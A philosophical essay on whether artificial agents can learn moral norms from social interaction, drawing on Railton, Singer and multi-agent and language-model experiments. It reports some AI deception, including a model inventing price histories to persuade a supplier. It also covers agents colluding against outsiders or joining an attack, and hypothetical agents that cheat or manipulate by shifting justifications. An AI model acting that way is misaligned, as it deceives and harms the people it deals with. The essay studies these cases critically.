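The need for default trust also doesn't explain why a learner would be kind to the people it trusts. A swindler would soon fail if he didn't rely on what people tell him, but relying on them doesn't make him care about them any more.

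Railton's lectures partly fill this gap. He says humans start with an ability to model the world and with "motivational priors", which include a readiness to cooperate with people outside their family and some concern for others' welfare that doesn't depend on what those others can offer. In the third lecture, he adds that people contribute to shared efforts without expecting any particular return, enjoy succeeding together, worry about their reputations, and will accept a loss to punish someone who has treated a third party unfairly. He thinks the overlap among these motives makes cooperation more reliable, just as backups make an engineered system safer.

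He concludes that designers should put as many of these motives as they can into an artificial agent's reward function, the measure of success that it learns to increase. This is sensible advice, but it means that living with others isn't enough, because the designers would supply much of the concern and the agent would learn from social life how to act on it.

In an interview with Katrien Devolder, Railton gives the example of automated fishing boats. If each boat values only its own catch, the boats will overfish. If each also values how the others do to some extent, they can learn to fish sustainably. Suppose there are four boats, and an extra day at sea adds 10 to a boat's catch but reduces every boat's later catches by 4. A boat that counts only its own results gains 6 by going out. If all four go, each gains 10 but loses 16, leaving it 6 worse off. A boat will stay in port if it counts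 the other boats' losses at more than half the value of its own.

Such boats consider only one another, so they could still ruin a village that fishes the same water from rowing boats. Railton describes a similar problem in a crowded car park, where all the Teslas might secretly coordinate to mislead other drivers and take the spaces. He expects the public to demand regulation in response. Agents that cooperate well with one another may therefore need outsiders to restrain them.

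### Reasonable cars and selfish ones

Railton considers the objection that an artificial agent might take people's interests into account only out of self-interest. He answers with the example of self-driving cars. To merge into heavy traffic, a car must work out what other drivers intend, signal its own intentions and sometimes give way. Railton argues that purely self-interested cars would get stuck, because none of them would cooperate first. Successful cars would have to be "reasonable" in a sense he takes from Hobbes. They would cooperate first without a guarantee, return other drivers' cooperation and forgive those who stopped cheating.

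This claim is too strong, because selfish agents can also cooperate when they expect to meet again or when others know their records. He himself suggests that cars could share ratings of one another. Two cars waiting at a junction are not in a prisoner's dilemma either. If the other car is standing still, a selfish car does best by driving on. They need a convention about who goes first, and selfish cars can follow one because it saves them from collisions.

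Being reasonable can also put an agent at a disadvantage. According to Railton, drivers in California learned that they could cut in front of Google's Waymo cars, which would stop and wait while traffic piled up behind them. The cars had to become more assertive, but this doesn't show that they should have become ruthless, since even a good driver doesn't let everyone push in. Dealing with people can therefore teach an agent to give way less as well as more.

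### Exploiting a community and building one

Railton grants that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by taking advantage of others. Such people weaken his argument more than psychopathy supports it, because they suggest that even in humans a capable mind can manage without much concern for other people.

He replies that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building and sustaining one. People who score high on Machiavellian traits are more likely to play trust games in the selfish way that economists call rational. But no known society is made up mostly of such people, and he says the societies that cooperate most effectively depart furthest from this selfish play. If self-driving cars shared what they learned on the road, they could all learn to drive safely in more situations than if each used its data to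 gain an advantage over the others. He thinks the aim of AI research is closer to building such a community than to exploiting one.

He may well be right about communities, but his reply doesn't show that every capable member has to be cooperative, just as the need for genuine money doesn't show that nobody can profit from counterfeiting. An agent that joins human society now can benefit from language, science and markets that it didn't help to create.

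An artificial agent may not need to cooperate to learn. Infants depend on adults who might lose interest in an unresponsive child, so being friendly helps them learn. But engineers can train a language model on billions of sentences that people wrote, regardless of how the model would treat them. Sharing driving data doesn't require trust either if one company owns all the cars, because the company can program them to share it.

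A capable agent can also use what it knows about people against them. When Opus 5.5 made up price histories in the Andon Labs test, it presumably drew on some grasp of what would persuade a supplier. A defender of Railton could say that the model was still capable of responding to ethical considerations, but that the instruction to make money led it to ignore them. That may be true, but if a single instruction can stop an agent from using this capacity, it hardly matters that the capacity itself is difficult to remove.

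Railton's argument therefore supports the claim that artificial agents may come to have moral norms by interacting with humans, but not that they must. The weaker claim is most of what he argues for, since his chapter sets out to explain how ethically sensitive machines might be possible. An agent that starts out cooperative, gives some weight to other people's interests and has to build its knowledge together with them could plausibly learn a good deal of morality. But the same experience could make an agent that starts out indifferent to those interests better at manipulating people. Railton also says superintelligent machines should be able to see that humans are more valuable as partners than as servants. This argument appeals to the machines' own interests, and it is weaker when they are much more powerful than humans.

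### Whether the motives would have to evolve

Humans probably owe their cooperative motives partly to evolution, and someone could argue that artificial agents would have to evolve theirs too. One possible reason is that nobody knows how to fully specify concern for others, so it could be easier to let many varied agents compete and to copy the ones that treat others well.

Another reason, which seems weaker, might be that motives installed by a designer would not belong to the agent. People didn't choose the dispositions they were born with either, yet nobody thinks a child's kindness belongs to natural selection. Railton told Devolder that once an agent is running, the values it acts on are its own, even if someone else supplied them.

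Evolution would favor whatever helped agents multiply. If café owners buy more copies of the purchasing agents that save them the most money, an agent that cheats only departing suppliers could spread faster than an honest one, and the owners might never find out where the savings came from. Honest agents would do better only if buyers valued honesty and could recognize it. Designers who reward agents for profit alone would face the same problem, so letting agents evolve wouldn't make moral concern any more certain.

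### Interests, trust and accountability

Maximilian Kiener, in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, welcomes the lectures but doubts that their argument can rely so heavily on comparisons with humans. Changing a few carefully chosen pixels in a photograph of Railton could make an image-recognition program identify him as Mount Everest, while a person would see no difference. Artificial systems can therefore reach the right answers in very different ways from humans. An agent that had learned to recognise distress from examples might do well for years and then miss distress that any child would notice.

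Kiener's other objections concern the social contract. Its parties are supposed to have interests, benefit from cooperating, trust one another and hold one another accountable. He argues that none of this applies to artificial agents in the way it applies to people.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected from the audience that satisfying an interest makes someone's life go better, and that AI systems have no well-being to improve. Railton accepted that their interests differ from human ones but insisted that they are genuine, because events can advance or set back the objectives in the systems' value functions. Kiener thinks the same doubt applies to benefits, since "benefit" may be only a metaphor when nobody feels better off.

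Railton gave Devolder the example of an artificial agent that lends someone money it has made by trading and is never repaid. He thinks this would be unfair to the agent, and that it doesn't matter that the borrower has feelings and the agent doesn't. Many people would share his reaction to the borrower. But if setting back an agent's objectives is enough to harm it, then anyone who beats a chess program harms it, which is hard to believe.

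This dispute matters more for what people owe to machines than for whether a machine could have moral norms. An agent with no well-being could still give weight to the baker's interests, which are real whether or not the agent has any of its own. The doubt about benefits does affect the idea of a contract, which is supposed to offer each side something that makes its life better.

Kiener points out that a friend who promises to help someone move house and doesn't turn up has betrayed them, whereas a computer that breaks down has only let them down. People normally reserve trust for full moral agents, and Railton says repeatedly that AI systems are not full moral agents. When he talks about trusting a car, he mostly means counting on its signals. The baker can count on an agent in this sense if it has paid her every week for a year, but it could betray her only if it had taken on a commitment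 to her.

Finally, Kiener argues that artificial agents are not yet accountable to people, or to one another, in any morally relevant sense, and Railton agrees. Railton did tell Devolder that an agent could have a contractual obligation, since part of what people mean by an obligation is that failing to meet it brings a penalty. But a penalty on its own works like a price. If paying the baker late costs 20 euros and earns 30, an agent that treats the penalty as a price will pay late every time. An agent that regarded itself as answerable to the baker would see that she still had a complaint against it after it paid the 20 euros.

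## Norms held in place by sanctions

A large enough penalty can keep an agent in line even if the agent only weighs it against the benefit of breaking the rule. Members of human groups routinely watch what others do, expect them to conform and punish those who don't, with anything from a frown to expulsion. The punisher is often someone the breach didn't hurt, unlike the baker who stops deliveries because she was wronged. If living among others pushes artificial agents toward moral norms, this kind of group pressure is an obvious candidate for the cause.

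### Why compliance pays whatever the rule says

Suppose the café's agent collects its deliveries from a depot that eleven local businesses share. Members expect one another to return empty crates the same day, which costs the agent 2 euros in driver's wages. If it keeps the crates overnight, there is a 0.8 chance that another member will notice and hold on to the shared trolley the next morning, and working without the trolley costs the agent 3 euros. Keeping the crates therefore costs it 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 euros on average, which is more than the 2 euros it costs to return them, so a selfish agent returns them.

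More generally, a selfish agent complies when

(chance of a sanction) × (size of the sanction) > (cost of complying).

If the sanction is 3 euros and returning a crate costs 2 euros, the agent has reason to return crates only when the chance of being punished for a breach is above two thirds. That chance depends partly on how many members are watching. If each of the ten others independently has a 15% chance of noticing and punishing a breach, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.8. If four of them leave the depot, it falls to 0.62. A breach then costs only 1.87 euros on average, which is less than the cost of returning a crate, so the agent stops returning them.

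The same calculation applies whatever the rule requires. Suppose the members instead expect one another to turn away drivers from the next town who ask for help with unloading. Helping would earn the agent 2 euros, so obeying the rule costs it 2 euros, and the sanction for helping is the same as before. The agent turns the drivers away for the same reason it returns the crates.

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, similarly concluded that in evolution, punishment can sustain cooperation in a large group, but can also sustain any other behavior, whether or not it benefits the group. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* gives gender-role norms as an example of norms that don't always benefit society. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that people also often follow norms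 they don't endorse.

This doesn't mean that groups that punish usually have bad rules. A group with a ruinous rule may lose its members or collapse, and people often argue about a rule before they enforce it. In that case, the arguments and collapses explain why the surviving rules are good, and the sanctions explain only why members follow them.

### Who bears the cost of punishing

If the threat of punishment explains why people cooperate, something else has to explain why they punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that someone who punishes a cheat makes a sacrifice that benefits the whole group, so members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better. Suppose withholding the trolley takes time and causes bad feeling that a member would pay half a euro to avoid. Each member would rather someone else did it. If they all wait, the chance of a sanction falls to zero and the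 crates stop coming back.

One remedy is to punish members who ignore a breach. If they also face a 0.8 chance of losing 3 euros, ignoring a breach costs them 2.4 euros on average, while punishing it costs only 0.5 euros. Groups have rules about punishing, called metanorms, which vary substantially across societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. But then someone has to punish the members who ignore a failure to punish, and so on.

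The problem shrinks if most people comply. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) argue in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that punishing evolves more easily than cooperating, even among people who meet only once, because a readiness to punish costs less as breaches become rarer, whereas cooperating costs the same however many others cooperate. If a member deals with a breach on one day in a hundred, its readiness to punish costs it an average of half a cent a day, while returning its own crates still costs 2 euros a day.

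In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis explore the hypothesis that many humans are predisposed to punish people who break norms that benefit the group, even when doing so reduces their own evolutionary fitness. Artificial agents don't inherit this predisposition, but they may not need it, because posting a bad review takes a program almost no effort. However, easy punishment makes every rule easier to enforce, including bad ones, such as a rule against helping drivers from the next town.

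### A taboo on harmless berries

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied how agents learn to punish and comply. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behavior by trial and error to increase its reward. The agents lived on a grid where 24 kinds of berry grew, each with its own color. Every berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. 100 steps after an agent ate it, the value of each berry the agent ate fell to 1 point. Agents ate many other berries during the delay, so it was hard for them to learn which kind was poisonous.

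Agents could also fire a beam at one another; the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. Some groups had a taboo on the poisonous berry. An agent that ate it changed color to the others, and anyone who hit the marked agent earned 35 points, a net gain of 15. Other groups also had a taboo on a harmless berry, and the rest had no taboos. The researchers compared how quickly and how stably the agents learned to punish and comply, and how much reward they collected.

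The taboo on the poisonous berry helped. An agent loses 3 points for each poisonous berry it eats, so it takes twelve berries to do as much damage as one hit from the beam, and a hit can come soon after the agent eats the berry. More surprisingly, the pointless second taboo helped too. Agents learned to punish and comply faster and more stably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. The later journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), reports that the second taboo raised overall returns, probably because two forbidden berries give agents more breaches from which to learn how punishing works.

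Pointless rules can also show members whether their group still enforces anything. An earlier simulation study, *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019), found that groups with silly rules were better at keeping their members when confidence in enforcement suddenly fell, provided the rules imposed a small enough burden. At the depot, a newcomer who hears someone scolded for parking on the wrong side can guess that missing crates will cause trouble too.

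The agents in the berry game could not tell the useful taboo from the silly one unless they had worked out for themselves which berry was poisonous. Either way, they learned to avoid a berry if eating it got them shot. People can be in a similar position. Köster and colleagues describe Latin American groups that add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. Most can't say why, except that it is their tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can kill. An agent can therefore gain a good deal by following rules it doesn't understand. But it would also follow bad rules, since its only test of a rule is whether the group punishes those who break it.

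The game's rules also determined which berries were taboo, so the agents didn't have to create a norm. Each justified hit earned the punisher a net 15 points, so no agent enforced a taboo at a loss. The experiment shows that selfish agents can learn to police one another when they gain from it, but not that they would do so at a loss.

### Agents that punish as their group does

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents had to form the norms themselves. Each agent had a classifier that learned from past cases to predict whether the group would punish a given behavior. The agents shared a public record of every punishment and every occasion on which one agent could have punished another but didn't. The designers gave each agent a small extra reward for punishing whatever its classifier expected the group to punish.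 In the main experiments, punishing anything else brought a penalty twice the size of that reward.

In one game, sixteen agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue. The more patches there were of one color, the faster berries of that color grew back, so the group gained by settling on a single color. But half the agents got 2 points from a red berry and 1 from any other, while the other half got 2 points from a green one. Planting also took time that an agent could have spent eating, so each agent did best if the others did the planting.

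The researchers measured the share of patches with the most common color, the group's total reward and the number of punishments. Over 20 runs, the agents with classifiers raised the most common color's average share above 50% and earned more than ordinary learning agents. They didn't punish noticeably more, so the gain must have come from a change in how they used punishment. In a second game, where groups had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, the agents with classifiers also earned more, but they punished more often.

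Early accidents strongly influenced which norm a group adopted. If agents happened to plant blue at the start and to punish those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the group could keep planting blue. Some groups ended up with mostly blue berries, which no agent preferred. An all-red group averages 1.5 points a berry, because half the agents get 2 and half get 1, while everyone in an all-blue group gets 1. Vinitsky and colleagues add that in some games their agents might arrive only at harmful or deeply unfair norms.

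The agents also did better with a complete public record than when they learned only from punishments they saw themselves, though even then they beat ordinary agents. When the classifiers kept learning throughout the second game, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. The researchers aren't sure why, but the agents may have forgotten the rules. Once nobody does a forbidden thing, no new punishments enter the record, so the classifier may lose the rule and the behavior can return. If that is the explanation, the agents had learned only to avoid sanctions.

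### Motives that designers supply

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that inferred a group's rules by watching experienced members, without any punishments to learn from. The agents learned the rules quickly and sustained them as members came and went. Groups could also converge on shared norms when they started with none. But the agents complied with the rules they inferred because their designers had built them to. The paper addresses how agents learn the content of norms and leaves open what motivates them to comply. It suggests that agents with no built-in disincentive to break a rule might learn to comply because they expect punishment.

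Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, supplied a motive that looks more moral. Their simulated vehicles meet at an intersection and learn who should go first. Each also has a term for guilt, which it subtracts from the value of going first when the other vehicle has had a much worse time:

guilt = β × (other's cost − own cost − *c*), or zero if that is negative.

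Here β is the agent's tendency to feel guilt, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the inequality it will tolerate. Suppose a car with the right of way has waited 3 seconds, the other car has waited 12, β is 0.5 and *c* is 4. The guilt is then 0.5 × (12 − 3 − 4) = 2.5. The car subtracts guilt each time it goes first in such a situation, and eventually learns to give way. In simulations, these agents increased the total benefit and distributed it more fairly.

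This comes closer to a moral norm than berry taboos do, because the car gives weight to the other driver's wait even when nobody will punish it for not doing so. But this concern comes from β, which the designers chose, and Mashayekhi and colleagues say that "guilt" is only a metaphor here. The model also relies on the assumption that each car knows how long the others would wait, though a selfish car would have reason to exaggerate its own wait if it could.

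An experiment could test whether an agent has come to care about a norm for its own sake. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes treating this as a matter of degree and measuring it by how much compliance changes with outside rewards. At the depot, researchers could reduce the chance of a sanction from 0.8 to 0.5, so that the agent would do better by not returning the crates, and see whether it still returns them. However, the agent might also keep returning them out of blind habit, as with the retiring baker.

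They could also vary what other members do. The same paper reports a common view that people follow social norms only if others who matter to them do so or approve, while moral norms hold unconditionally. An agent with a moral norm of helping stranded drivers would keep helping them after everyone else at the depot had stopped.

### Ten language models in a café

Language models start out knowing a great deal about how people behave, whereas the learning agents described so far knew almost nothing. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) placed ten characters, run with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a simulated town and focused on its café. Some characters liked to smoke in public, talk loudly or leave tips, and others disliked these things. Three were norm entrepreneurs, characters who try to win others over to their own standards. All three favored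 quiet in public places and a ban on smoking indoors, and two also favored tipping.

The characters talked to one another, noticed conflicts and each kept a list of the standards they had accepted. In all five runs, all ten characters had accepted the rules about smoking and noise and were following them by the end of the second simulated day. Conflicts rose at first and then nearly disappeared. Tipping also caught on in every run, although it took longer and the characters had started evenly divided. One smoker, Carlos, apologized when another character complained, lit up again twelve minutes later, and accepted the ban after one of the entrepreneurs spoke to him. The next day he reminded someone else of it.

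The characters' compliance with norms is poor evidence that social life gave them a motive to comply, because the program instructed each character to consider its list of norms whenever it made plans or acted. Carlos seems to have been converted, since he started to enforce a ban that went against his own tastes and the only sanctions he met were two mild rebukes. But once the ban was on his list, the software kept reminding him of it. This is still a reasonable way to build characters who take norms into account.

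Researchers' usual measure of success has the same limitation. According to *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020), they typically count a norm as having emerged once a set percentage of agents follow it, whatever the agents' reasons.

### Norms from interaction or from training text

Experiments on language models have a more basic difficulty. The models learned from human writing, which often mentions that people shouldn't smoke in cafés. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that models may already contain human norms, though they argue that models often have a poor grasp of norms specific to one culture. So when a group of models becomes polite and cooperative, it is unclear whether the interaction produced the norm or only brought out manners that each model already had.

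Running the experiment five times doesn't help, because every run used the same agents with the same preferences. It would be better to question each model alone as well. Suppose the agents have to pick one of two meaningless signals, A or B, and 60% of them pick A when alone. If interaction makes no difference, about six agents in a group of ten will use A. If interaction creates a convention, nearly everyone in a group will use the same signal, and some groups will settle on B.

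To test norms with moral content, researchers could have the entrepreneurs campaign for an unfamiliar rule, such as that whoever arrives last pays for everyone's lunch, and compare these groups with others that have no entrepreneurs. If the characters adopted the lunch rule as readily as the smoking ban, interaction would be the better explanation, whereas if they drifted back to paying for themselves, their training would be. But a clear success would be awkward for anyone who hopes that social life makes agents moral, because it would show that a group can talk its members into an arbitrary rule as easily as a considerate one.

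In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) control for what models already know by writing 50 arbitrary norms that a model is unlikely to have met in training, such as bans on certain exits or an obligation to queue in a zigzag. A newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a simulated place such as a café or a clothing shop. For 200 steps it watches the others and pursues its own task. Whenever anyone breaks the hidden norm, a red cross visible to everyone appears on them. The newcomer then has to complete new tasks without ever breaking the norm, though the shortest route always breaks it.

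The table shows how often newcomers finished the task and kept the norm throughout, both where they had learned it and in an unfamiliar place.

| | Same place | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm in advance | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The human figures come from 50 people who tried half of the norms, and they count only the best performance on each. They show that the tasks are feasible but overstate how well an average person would do. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when the researchers told it the norm, so it failed mostly because it hadn't worked out the norm.

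The models learned mainly from their own breaches, less from seeing others break the norm, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly inferred that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 violations of this supposed rule go unpenalized, but revised the inference only after it was penalized itself. Human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes. Training a small model on related exercises raised its success on unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7% at best, and the model still learned almost as little from other agents' behavior as before.

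These results suggest that strong models can learn a new norm from interaction, which is more than the town experiment could establish. They are weaker evidence about how norms arise, because the researchers chose each norm and the other agents followed a script. The test also doesn't measure whether a norm is good. Some of the 50 norms assign doors or seats by the color of an agent's shirt, which marks its social group, and a newcomer that learns to send each group through its own door gets a perfect score. That is fair in a test of how well a model picks up local rules, but such a score would not show whether the model had any moral norms.

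### Whether group norms protect outsiders

Most of these experiments look at how agents treat members of their own group. The café's agent also deals with outsiders, who can't punish it. Suppose the depot's members agree never to bid against one another for a local farmer's strawberries. A higher bid would earn the agent 2 euros but bring the usual 0.8 chance of a 3-euro sanction. So the agent doesn't raise its bid, and the farmer gets a lower price. She is worse off the more reliably the members keep their agreements with one another.

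Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, consider such possibilities on a larger scale. In one of their scenarios, trading agents in an electricity market tacitly collude. In another, agents that handle social welfare end up rating people, though nobody planned a rating system. The researchers constructed these scenarios to identify risks, so they don't show how often such things happen. But cooperation among agents has already harmed others. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that many agents communicating with one another had joined an attack on a company.

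Human groups sometimes punish their members for mistreating outsiders. A club may expel someone for beating a dog, even though the dog can't complain and the beating doesn't harm the club. The sanction holds the rule in place, but the rule probably exists because some members cared about dogs. Groups may also protect outsiders who could retaliate, or whose good opinion they need. Artificial agents could learn to treat powerful outsiders well for the same reasons, but that wouldn't help the farmer much.

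Vinitsky and colleagues suggest a way for some people outside the group to help make its rules, as members do. Human drivers could honk at self-driving cars or leave them one-star reviews, and the cars could learn from these sanctions just as they learn from one another's. This would be an improvement because the agents would have a record of what people object to.

The influence people gained would depend on their numbers. Suppose a purchasing agent's classifier predicts whatever happened in most similar cases. The record contains 90 occasions when someone could have punished an agent for paying a farmer late. On 80 occasions the witness was another agent, which did nothing, and on the other 10 it was a farmer, who complained. The classifier estimates a one-in-nine chance of disapproval and therefore classifies late payment as acceptable to the group.

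Designers could give human complaints extra weight. In this example, each complaint would have to count more than eight times as much as an agent's silence to change the prediction. But people sometimes complain unfairly. Drivers honk at learners who are doing nothing wrong, and an agent that learned from the honking would learn the drivers' impatience. Extra weight also wouldn't help anyone who can't complain, such as a farmer with no account on the review site.

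The built-in motive to punish as the group does makes this worse. Suppose one purchasing agent started to penalize the others for paying farmers late. Its own classifier would predict that the group approved of late payment, so each penalty would reduce its reward, and it would soon learn to stop. Yet a norm that protected the farmers would have to begin with a member that penalized late payment while the others approved of it.

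## Singer on how reasoning widens moral concern

An agent that penalized others for paying farmers late, when its whole group approved of late payment, would need a standard that didn't come from the group. The philosopher Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning can provide one. On his account, people at first cared about relatives, partners and members of their own group. They then had to give one another reasons for what they did, and those reasons applied to more people than anyone had intended.

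### From growls to reasons

Singer begins with behavior that humans share with other animals. He provisionally defines an animal as altruistic when it benefits another at some disadvantage to itself. Dolphins, for example, hold a badly wounded companion at the surface so it can breathe, and may do so for hours. Natural selection can favor helping relatives, who carry many of the same genes, and helping partners who return the help. Singer adds a weaker tendency to favor one's own group over others. He thinks early humans had all these tendencies before they had anything he would call ethics.

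A dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without having to explain the difference. Once humans could talk, they could ask each other for explanations. Singer imagines a woman who says that she may take the nuts others have gathered, but that nobody may take hers. If they ask why, she needs a reason the whole group could accept, so she can't just say that the arrangement suits her. She might say that good warriors deserve more nuts, but then anyone who fights as well as she does should get as many, and she should get fewer when her skill declines.

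Early groups probably settled most of these questions by custom. Customs apply to individuals impartially, at least in form, though they can oppress women or the poor as a class. Applying them takes reasoning; English judges, for instance, can spend days working out what past decisions imply for a new case. But people can reason this way without questioning the customs themselves.

People start to question their customs when they see that other societies have different ones. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They refused at any price. He then asked some Indians, who did eat their dead parents, what they would take to burn them instead, and they were just as horrified. One response is relativism, the view that everyone should follow the customs of their own society, but Singer points out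 that this doesn't follow from the fact that customs differ. He prefers Socrates's response, which was to ask what could justify any custom.

He also cites the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who found that people often go through a period of relativism after they stop relying on convention. All the students Kohlberg studied eventually decided that morality had some rational basis. Students are an unusual group, though, since their teachers presumably encouraged them to look for reasons.

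### A claim to more bread

Suppose the baker's oven breaks down and she has only 60 loaves for two customers, the café and a nursing home, which normally take 50 each. The café's agent asks for its usual 50.

The agent could say that the café would make more money that way. But the nursing home can make the same kind of claim for itself, so this doesn't settle the dispute. The agent could say that the loaves should go to the business at 12 Mill Street. That avoids the word "we", but the address is just another way of picking out the café. The agent would do better to say that the baker should fill her biggest customer's order first, because this is a general rule that would apply to any customer in that position.

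R. M. Hare, who taught Singer at Oxford, thought moral judgments have to be general in this way. He held that a moral judgment is a prescription, something like a command, and that whoever makes it has to stand by it if the roles are reversed. This requirement is called universalisability. In a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Singer compared it to the Golden Rule. He said a moral judgment can't allow him to do something to Carroll but forbid Carroll to do the same to him, just because he is Peter Singer.

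The agent therefore has to accept that the café would get only 10 loaves if the nursing home became the bigger customer. If it would then argue that the baker should serve her oldest customer first, it never really accepted the rule about size. But even if it accepted that rule sincerely, the rule would still ignore what happens to the people who go without bread.

Hare's test, which Singer traces to the philosopher C. I. Lewis, is more demanding. The agent has to imagine living the life of each person affected, with that person's preferences, and then ask which outcome it would prefer overall. Suppose each missing loaf does 2 units of harm at the café, where customers can have a croissant, and 5 at the nursing home, where residents miss lunch. If the café gets 50 loaves, the home is 40 short and the harm is 200. If the home gets 50, the café is 40 short and the harm is 80, so the home should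 get its full order.

Singer calls the principle behind this calculation equal consideration of interests. A decision must give equal weight to the similar interests of everyone it affects, which doesn't mean that everyone gets the same amount. The units are invented, and he admits that preferences don't come with a ready measure of their strength. But the agent finally reasons that the bread should go where its absence would do the most harm. That reason no longer depends on who gives it, so the nursing home, the baker and a passer-by could all give it too.

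### Does impartiality require equal weight?

The rule about the biggest customer was general too, so Singer needs an argument for going further. He tries to eliminate the alternatives, such as the rule that everyone should pursue their own interests. Some people support this rule because they think competition makes everyone better off, but then their real principle is everyone's good. Others may simply like the rule. Singer says their preference should count for no more than any other of the same strength. Still others may claim that the rule is true whatever anyone prefers, but they would have to explain what such a truth could be and how anyone could know it. Here Singer relies on the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe.

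He uses the same argument against treating promises, justice or human rights as principles that hold independently of people's interests. A rule against lying can still be good, but only because people do better when they follow it.

Singer's argument is weakest in its treatment of preferences, where he assumes what he was trying to establish, that all preferences should be weighed equally. If someone wants people to keep their promises whatever the consequences, Singer gives that wish the same weight as everyone else's wishes. His opponents can also ask whether equal consideration is just his preference or is itself a strange objective truth. He answers that it relies only on the facts that people have interests and can take a point of view from which their own interests matter no more than anyone else's. But being able to take a point of view doesn't commit anyone to deciding from it. For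 example, the agent can also look at the bread shortage as the baker's insurer would, and nobody thinks it has to do what the insurer wants.

Singer later became more open to objective truth in ethics, as he wrote in the preface to the 2011 edition. He told Carroll that Hare had treated universalisability as part of the grammar of moral language, and that this wasn't enough for him. He turned instead to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that we could grasp some moral truths through reason, from what he called the point of view of the universe. Sidgwick's view gives equal consideration a more ambitious foundation, but it also undermines the argument by elimination, because if there can be objective moral truths, a duty to keep promises might be one of them.

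Singer's 1981 argument is also about what a group of people reasoning together should adopt. He says explicitly that what it is rational for one individual to do is a different question. The café's agent could agree that the town should share bread according to need and still ask why it should itself comply. That question is separate from whether agreeing would motivate it to act.

### The escalator

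Unlike the people in the bread example, who can all complain to the baker, outsiders often have nobody to complain to. Many moral codes that are fair within a group have given outsiders very little consideration. The Bible forbids the Israelites to treat one another as slaves but allows them to buy slaves from the surrounding nations. Singer also quotes a Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC that praises a man named Pythion for killing seven men in battle and says he brought sorrow to nobody on earth.

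Singer asks why reasoning should lead people beyond a morality of this kind, since a group often gains by ignoring everyone else. He replies that reasoning is like an escalator that leads upward and out of sight. Someone may step on meaning to go only a few meters and find it hard to get off before the end. An argument can lead to a conclusion that the person making it didn't want, unlike typing, which produces the words the typist intended.

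Singer compares the widening of moral concern to the development of mathematics. People who could count could divide up nuts, and when the nuts didn't divide evenly, they would in time discover fractions. Measuring land led to geometry, and geometry led to numbers that no fraction can express. The people who counted by cutting notches in a stick weren't aiming at any of this. Thomas Hobbes supposedly had a similar experience when he found a copy of Euclid open in a library. He swore the theorem on the page was impossible, then traced its proof back through earlier theorems until he reached axioms he couldn't reject.

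Singer thinks the demand for impartial reasons develops in the same way. In many parts of Europe, foreigners once couldn't inherit property. France's revolutionary assembly abolished its rule in 1790 because it conflicted with the brotherhood of all people. Plato had taken a smaller step much earlier by arguing that Greeks at war should stop enslaving other Greeks, though he still accepted their enslaving non-Greeks.

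The comparison with mathematics has a limit. Someone who accepts the rules of arithmetic and denies that seven is prime contradicts himself, but someone who says that every group should look after its own members does not, because people in any group could state that rule in the same words.

Singer would ask why belonging to a group matters so much. In *Outsiders*, he notes that many thinkers once found it obvious that they had special duties to people of their own race or religion. Most ethicists today don't find this obvious. If the strength of that old intuition wasn't a good enough reason to accept it, neither is the strength of present intuitions about fellow citizens. This is a good reason to examine such boundaries, but it doesn't show that all of them are arbitrary. Singer told Carroll that people shouldn't treat strangers exactly as they treat their own children, because everyone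 does better in a world with close relationships.

### Excuses, contact and reversals

People can also give impartial reasons without meaning them. Singer accepts that a warrior may argue for warriors' rights only because he is a warrior himself. But he thinks even pretending to be impartial lets moral reasoning begin, because others can later hold the warrior to his rule when it no longer suits him.

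How much this helps depends on how easily people can switch rules. Suppose the café's agent can cite five respectable reasons for claiming extra bread, such as the size of the café's order, how long the café has been a customer or how early it ordered. If each reason independently favors the café half the time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The agent can nearly always find a principle that justifies taking extra bread. The baker could catch the agent switching by keeping a record of the reasons it gave on earlier days. Without a record, she would face a well-argued case nearly every time, and a language model can write one in seconds.

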